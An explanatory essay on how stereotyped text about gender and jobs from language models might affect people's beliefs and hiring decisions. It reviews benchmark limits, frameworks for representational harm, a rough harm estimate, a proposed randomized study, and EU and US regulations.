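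These experiments support the idea that small differences in wording can put women off a job. But the women gave their opinions just after reading each advertisement, so the effect was immediate, and women who find a job less appealing may still apply for it. Emilio Castilla and Hye Jin Rho studied online job postings and ran a field experiment, and reported in 2023 that gendered wording had a negligible practical effect on who applied.

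Language models can also write job advertisements with male-biased wording. In *Looking for a Handsome Carpenter! Debiasing GPT-3 Job Advertisements*, Borchers, Gala and colleagues (2022) compared GPT-3's advertisements with real ones and found that the real ones scored 15.4% lower for such wording. Prompts that asked for an unbiased advertisement or mentioned diversity lowered GPT-3's score by only 1.3%. Further training on 127 of the least biased real advertisements lowered it by 41.8%. Borchers and colleagues acknowledge that the gender of the people who apply would be a better measure of bias than a count of words.

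Teachers are a better analogy for exposure that lasts years. In a 2019 study of Italian middle schools, Michela Carlana found that the gap between boys' and girls' maths results grew more when their maths teachers more strongly associated science with men on an Implicit Association Test. For each standard deviation increase in the strength of a teacher's association, the gap grew by roughly 0.03 standard deviations. Girls with these teachers were also less confident in maths and more likely to choose less demanding high schools.

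An effect of 0.03 is very small, but it occurred in real classrooms and came with a change in educational choices. This makes it more plausible that a person's stereotypes can affect the path of someone who relies on that person. It can't show that text alone would do the same, because teachers also explain, encourage, mark work and recommend a high school. Girls often followed that recommendation, which they could do without believing that maths is for boys. The comparison between teachers and chatbots will become closer if chatbots take over more of a teacher's work.

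Researchers have tested the effect of exposure that contradicts the stereotype by having female role models speak to students. Thomas Breda and colleagues arranged for women who worked in science to make one-hour visits to French high school classes, in a trial with about 20,000 pupils. Among girls in the final year of the science track, the share who went on to selective, male-dominated science programmes rose from 11% to 14.5%. The visits didn't clearly affect younger pupils' choices. Catherine Porter and Danila Serra invited two successful economics graduates to speak to introductory classes at an American university. The share of female students who later majored in economics rose by about 8 percentage points, from 9%.

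These trials are evidence that brief exposure can affect a later choice. But the visitors were real people who told their own stories, and many of the girls had probably met few women like them. One more male engineer in a chatbot's answer is neither new nor memorable, so the trials don't imply that it would discourage girls as much as the visitors encouraged them. The trials also don't show that the many female engineers in recent models' stories will encourage girls, because a name in a story gives a reader much less to identify with than a real visitor does.

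## How to assess a harm that is small, delayed and has many causes

No experiment has followed people from reading a language model's stereotyped text about gender and jobs to making an unfair decision months later, so developers and regulators have to judge the risk from indirect evidence, much of it benchmark scores. Benchmarks measure what a model writes but not the delayed harm, which would fall on a job applicant who might never have seen the text.

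### Why a benchmark score doesn't measure this harm

Developers often test for gender bias with short artificial sentences, such as one about a doctor who phoned a nurse. In the WinoBias benchmark, for example, a model gets a worse bias score if it is more accurate at linking "he" to a physician than at linking "she" to one.

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, examined whether such tests identify the model that stereotypes least in ordinary use. They had seven older models write bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary product users and exercises for people learning English, each about someone in one of 40 occupations. They scored these texts with the same formulas as the artificial tests. Two of the formulas use the share of texts about men, m, and the share about women, f, in each job:

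neutrality = average of |m − f|

skew = average of (m − f)

The choice of formula matters. If a model makes every engineer a man and every nurse a woman, and the list has equal numbers of stereotypically male and female jobs, its skew is 0, the best possible score, but its neutrality score is 1, the worst possible.

The middle-sized of the three Llama 2 models was the least biased on all three artificial tests. It was the least biased in only two of the nine comparisons on realistic tasks, fewer than the three expected from picking a model at random. Results also differed among the realistic tasks, so a model that writes balanced bedtime stories may still write stereotyped exercises. Three models are too few to estimate precisely how well the artificial tests predict bias on realistic tasks, but Lum and colleagues found a similar mismatch in Flan-PaLM, the other model family they tested.

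Some benchmarks also contain faulty questions. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) inspected sample questions from four benchmarks that test for stereotypes. The share of sampled questions with none of the flaws they looked for ranged from 0% to 58%, depending on the benchmark. One faulty question, labelled as a test of racial stereotypes, began with a remark about liking Norwegian salmon and continued with a sentence about an exchange student.

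Newer tests, such as *GenderBench* (2025) with its 60,469 prompts, cover more uses and kinds of bias. But even with better prompts, a test of outputs can't measure their effect on people, as Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*. For instance, finding that a model is racially biased doesn't show whether it changes a user's decisions. They add that most tests examine one answer at a time and treat all users as alike.

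Like the audits of stories and profiles, benchmarks don't measure how often people request such text, and they rarely measure effects on its readers. Of the 17 benchmarks that Rauh and colleagues examined, 14 cover harm to the people a text is about and four cover harm to its readers.

### Three accounts of representational harm

Researchers also disagree about what a better assessment should measure. Applying three proposals to the same sentence shows how they differ. Suppose a hospital asks a chatbot for a leaflet about an operation without saying who will perform it. The chatbot writes: "Your surgeon will visit you beforehand, and he will answer your questions."

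Katzman and colleagues would assess the sentence by its effect on women as a group. They divide representational harms into four types: reifying a group (treating its boundaries as natural and fixed), stereotyping it, demeaning it and erasing it. They developed these types for image-tagging software, but the types can also describe harms in text. The leaflet's sentence is closest to stereotyping, as when software tags female doctors as nurses. If the hospital had told the chatbot that the surgeon was a woman and it still wrote "he", the sentence would also be close to erasure. On this account, the harm affects the standing of all women, including those who never read the leaflet.

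Katzman and colleagues also describe five ways to measure bias and find that each can detect all four types of harm. They recommend combining several because none is definitive. An assessor could count the pronouns in thousands of leaflets, replace "surgeon" with "nurse" to see whether the pronoun changes, or look for an association between surgeons and men in the model's internal numbers. Solutions can also conflict. Changing "he" to "they" would avoid assuming a gender, but then no leaflet would identify a surgeon as a woman. All five methods examine the software or its training data, so they can't establish whether patients came to expect surgeons to be men.

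Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, would start with those patients. They argue that most definitions of representational harm focus on behaviour rather than what happens in people's minds. They extend the definition to changes in thoughts, feelings and emotions that could harm someone, and treat behaviour as evidence of such changes. After reading the leaflet, a schoolgirl might stop considering surgery as a career, a female surgeon might feel more pressure to prove herself, and another reader might not notice the pronoun. Their definition covers both pragmatic and experiential harm.

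Chien and Danks list existing psychological questionnaires that could measure these changes. Their suggestions for people who consider fewer options include a scale of regret about decisions. That scale might detect the harm to a woman who gave up a career in surgery and wishes she hadn't, but it would miss a girl who never thought of surgery and so has no decision to regret. Asking the girl which careers she would consider, before and after she reads such leaflets, would work better. Chien and Danks acknowledge that researchers would have to adapt many of the questionnaires, and that surveying users after every conversation would annoy them and bias the results.

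In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) separate what a system does from its effects on people, using the philosopher J. L. Austin's theory of how people do things by speaking. "Can you pass the salt?" is a string of words (the locution), makes a request (the illocution), and may lead someone to pass the salt (the perlocution). In the leaflet, the words include "he", the act is telling a patient about a visit, and the effects might include the patient expecting a man and, years later, a panel member doubting a female candidate. Corvi and colleagues also distinguish effects that occur when a system produces an output from effects that occur afterwards, and note that allocational harm can be of either kind.

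It is less clear whether Corvi and colleagues would count the sentence as stereotyping. They define a stereotyping act as one that presents the members of a group as similar to one another and different from other people, and treats the trait they share as a mark of truly belonging to the group. "Women don't become surgeons" would qualify, but they argue that "Sally is terrible at math" doesn't, because it is only about Sally and may be true of her. Although the "he" in the leaflet also refers to one person, the chatbot had no information about this surgeon, so it can't have been reporting a fact. Counting pronouns across many leaflets would show whether there is a pattern, but the paper focuses on individual outputs and leaves patterns to future work.

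Corvi and colleagues hold that an output causes representational harm when it further entrenches a harmful social hierarchy, and that this happens the moment the system produces it. If so, no study of readers could find that a stereotyping output was harmless. That may be reasonable for a moral judgment about the output, but finding out whether the output changes beliefs requires studying people. They accept this for another effect, reduced participation in public debate, which they say is best measured by studying behaviour over time under different experimental conditions. Delayed allocational harm is also best measured this way.

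An assessor can combine the three accounts. Katzman and colleagues' methods could establish how often a model writes "he", Corvi and colleagues' distinctions could specify which later effects to look for, and Chien and Danks' approach could help measure those effects in readers.

### A rough estimate along the path

Until someone measures the delayed effect directly, a rough calculation can indicate how large it might be:

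change in outcome = s × r × w

Here s is the shift in a person's judgment, r is the share of that shift that remains when the person makes a decision, and w is the weight of the belief in that decision.

Suppose months of reading stereotyped text lower a hiring panel member's estimate of a female surgeon's chance of success by 10 percentage points. If 30% of that shift remains when the panel meets, the estimate is still 3 points too low. The panel member also considers CVs, references and an interview, so suppose each point off the estimate lowers her chance of getting the job by only 0.2 points. Her chance then falls by 10 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.6 points, say from 50% to 49.4%. In 1,000 such decisions, about six fewer women would get the job.

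Doubling any factor doubles the result, so the factor with the widest plausible range matters most. The table changes one factor at a time and keeps the others at their original values.

| Factor | Low value | Change in outcome | High value | Change in outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in judgment (10 points) | 3 points | 0.18 points | 25 points | 1.5 points |
| Share remaining (30%) | 0% | None | 90% | 1.8 points |
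| Weight in the decision (0.2) | 0.05 | 0.15 points | 0.6 | 1.8 points |

With all three high values, the outcome would change by 13.5 points.

The range for the shift is based roughly on the image-search experiments, which moved people's beliefs by about 3 points for familiar jobs and 27 for unfamiliar ones. The high weight, about 0.6, comes from Vlasceanu and Amodio's first hiring experiment, where changed beliefs accounted for about two thirds of a 25-point difference in hiring. The weight is probably much lower for an employer who has read the CVs, but the low weight is a guess.

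The least known factor is how long a change in belief lasts. Nobody has measured how much of a change caused by a model's text about gender and jobs remains after even a week. In the studies of racial bias and conspiracy theories, what remained ranged from nothing detectable within days to nearly all of the change after two months.

Multiplying averages from separate studies could also give the wrong answer, because people whose beliefs stay shifted for longer may rely on them more. Suppose half of a group keeps the whole 10-point shift and gives it a weight of 0.4, while the other half keeps none of it and gives it no weight. The average share remaining is 50% and the average weight is 0.2. Multiplying these by the 10-point shift gives a change of 1 point, but the true average change is 2 points.

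### What to compare a model with

The size of the shift in judgment depends on the baseline it is measured against. Suppose women hold 25% of the posts in a profession. A chatbot makes 35% of the characters it writes in that profession women, and people writing without AI make 10% of them women. The chatbot's figure is 10 percentage points above women's actual share of the posts and 25 points above their share in text written without AI.

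| Baseline | Share of women | How the chatbot compares | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 50% | 15 points too few women | Whether the model presents the job as equally open to both |
| Labour statistics | 25% | 10 points too many women | Whether the model describes the workforce accurately |
| No AI | 10% | 25 points more women | Whether the chatbot changes what people would otherwise read |

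*Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the first two baselines to assess the pronouns and names that models use for different jobs. Benchmark designers have also chosen different baselines. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues note that StereoSet treats a model as ideal if it is equally likely to produce stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences. Winogender's designers compare a model's errors with US occupational statistics.

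Equal numbers of women and men and labour statistics are both standards for what the text should show. Equal numbers would give readers an inaccurate idea of who does the job today, while labour statistics partly reflect past discrimination and differ between countries. Comparing the text with either one doesn't show whether a model has made anyone's beliefs more stereotyped, because that depends on what the person would have read or heard without the model.

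The "no AI" baseline comes closer, but it covers several alternatives, since a student without a chatbot might ask an uncle, search the web or get no advice. But a developer usually wants to know whether to change the model, and can find out by comparing it with a less biased version. The two comparisons can give opposite results, because a chatbot may be less biased than the uncle and still do more harm than a version the company could release instead.

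### Many causes of one decision

Even with a good baseline, we can rarely say that a chatbot caused a particular rejection. Suppose a manager rejects a female candidate if his doubts about her reach 10 on some scale. Colleagues' remarks contributed 7 and a chatbot's text contributed 4. He would have hired her if either had been absent, so the rejection depended on both, and it would make no sense to say that the chatbot was responsible for 4/11 of it.

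Chien and Danks expect that linking psychological harm to particular conversations could require following users for years or even decades. They suggest learning from researchers who have faced similar problems in studying films and online education. They note that effects too small to justify action for one person may justify it when added up across a group.

An experiment can measure a chatbot's total effect without tracing individual cases. If researchers randomly assign people to two versions of a chatbot, the other influences on them, such as colleagues, relatives and films, should be similar in both groups on average. Suppose one group later chooses women in 500 of 1,000 decisions and the other in 494. If the study is large enough to rule out chance, the researchers can attribute the difference to the chatbot version, though they can't identify the six women who would otherwise have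 been chosen. That evidence could be enough for a regulator to act on, but it wouldn't help a rejected candidate prove a case in court.

Such an experiment could still underestimate the total effect, because people in both groups also read what their colleagues write with AI. It would measure only the added effect of a person's own chatbot.

### A study that could measure the delayed effect

A suitable study would recruit people who regularly write about others as part of their job, such as managers and careers advisers. The researchers would randomly give half of them an ordinary chatbot and the other half a version adjusted to give the same advice about a biography whatever the person's gender. Neither group would know which version it had. A third group could work without AI as the other baseline, though keeping people away from chatbots for weeks might be difficult.

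Participants would use the chatbot in their normal work for perhaps twelve weeks. With their permission, the researchers would record how much text about men and women each person read. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a study that combined millions of ChatGPT conversations with repeated surveys of users' well-being. Such studies capture normal use, but without random assignment they can't easily show what caused a change.

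The researchers would test participants' beliefs before the study, just after withdrawing the chatbot, and again one and six months later. They would ask participants to estimate how many women do certain jobs and, separately, to say how well those jobs suit women, and would include questions on other subjects to disguise the purpose. At the six-month test, participants would also do a hiring task without AI, choosing between equally qualified candidates whose CVs had been randomly assigned men's or women's names. The results would show whether the chatbot affected beliefs, how long any change lasted and whether hiring decisions differed.

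To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d (Cohen's d) at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

participants. For d = 0.1, that is about 1,570 people. If 30% drop out, the researchers need to recruit 1,570 / 0.7, or about 2,240 per group, which makes roughly 4,490 for two groups and 6,730 for three. Recruiting extra people makes up for the lost numbers but not for bias, which could arise if, say, women who noticed the stereotypes were more likely to leave.

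If half the participants hardly used their chatbot, an effect of 0.1 among the rest would average 0.05 across the whole group, and the study would need about 6,280 people left in each group after dropout. The researchers should still compare everyone as originally assigned, because people who choose to use a chatbot heavily may differ from those who don't.

Even this study might miss an effect as small as the one in the rough estimate. Suppose each participant makes 20 choices between a man and a woman and would otherwise choose at random. The standard deviation across participants in the share of women chosen would then be about 11 percentage points, so a d of 0.1 would be a difference of 1.1 points. To reliably detect a difference of 0.6 points, the study would need about 5,400 people per group, or about 70 choices per person instead of 20. It would need even more if people differed consistently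 in whom they preferred.

A finding of no difference would still be useful. With 1,570 people per group, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.07 either side of the estimate, so an estimate of zero would rule out all but very small average effects of that chatbot over that period. If the study did find an effect, it could make benchmarks more useful. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that once experiments have linked a pattern in a model's output to an effect on people, developers can use an inexpensive test for that pattern as an indicator of the effect.

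### What current rules require

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires some organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use a high-risk AI system. High-risk systems include those intended for recruiting staff, evaluating them or deciding on promotions. Under Article 27, the duty applies mainly to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services. They have to describe how and how often they will use the system, which people it is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm to those people, how humans will oversee the system and what they will do if that harm occurs.

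A public hospital that ranks job applicants with AI would therefore have to consider immediate allocational harm to women. A private employer using the same software usually wouldn't have to do this assessment, and a chatbot that only writes leaflets or stories isn't normally high-risk. The article doesn't mention the beliefs of the staff who use a system. A hospital could list changes in its recruiters' beliefs among the risks, but it doesn't have to test for them after the recruiters stop using the software.

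The Act also prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. An unintended tendency to call surgeons "he" is unlikely to fall under this prohibition.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems in areas such as employment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Fazlioglu reports in *Rewriting the rules of AI* that the amendment also brought "greater allowances" for the assessments under Article 27.

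According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amendments let more organisations process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, but don't require anyone to look for it. This permission matters less for gender than for ethnicity or disability, because EU data protection law doesn't class a person's sex as sensitive data.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, has a safety chapter that applies to the most advanced models. It lists four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation includes the strategic distortion of people's beliefs, but a stereotype that a model learned from its training text isn't strategic. Developers must also consider other large-scale risks to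 fundamental rights and society. They could include the gradual spread of stereotypes among these, but the code doesn't single it out.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its Generative AI Profile in July 2024. This guidance, also voluntary, lists harmful bias among twelve risks. NIST suggests measuring stereotypes in outputs with benchmarks such as Winogender, in which Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues found 58% of questions free of flaws. NIST also suggests field tests of how likely people are to encounter biased content. In July 2025, the US government's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the broader framework that the profile accompanies.

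NIST's recommendation to study how users perceive AI-generated content and how they may act on it comes closest to providing the missing evidence. Such a study could test users' beliefs about gender and jobs, but NIST doesn't recommend retesting users after they stop using the model.
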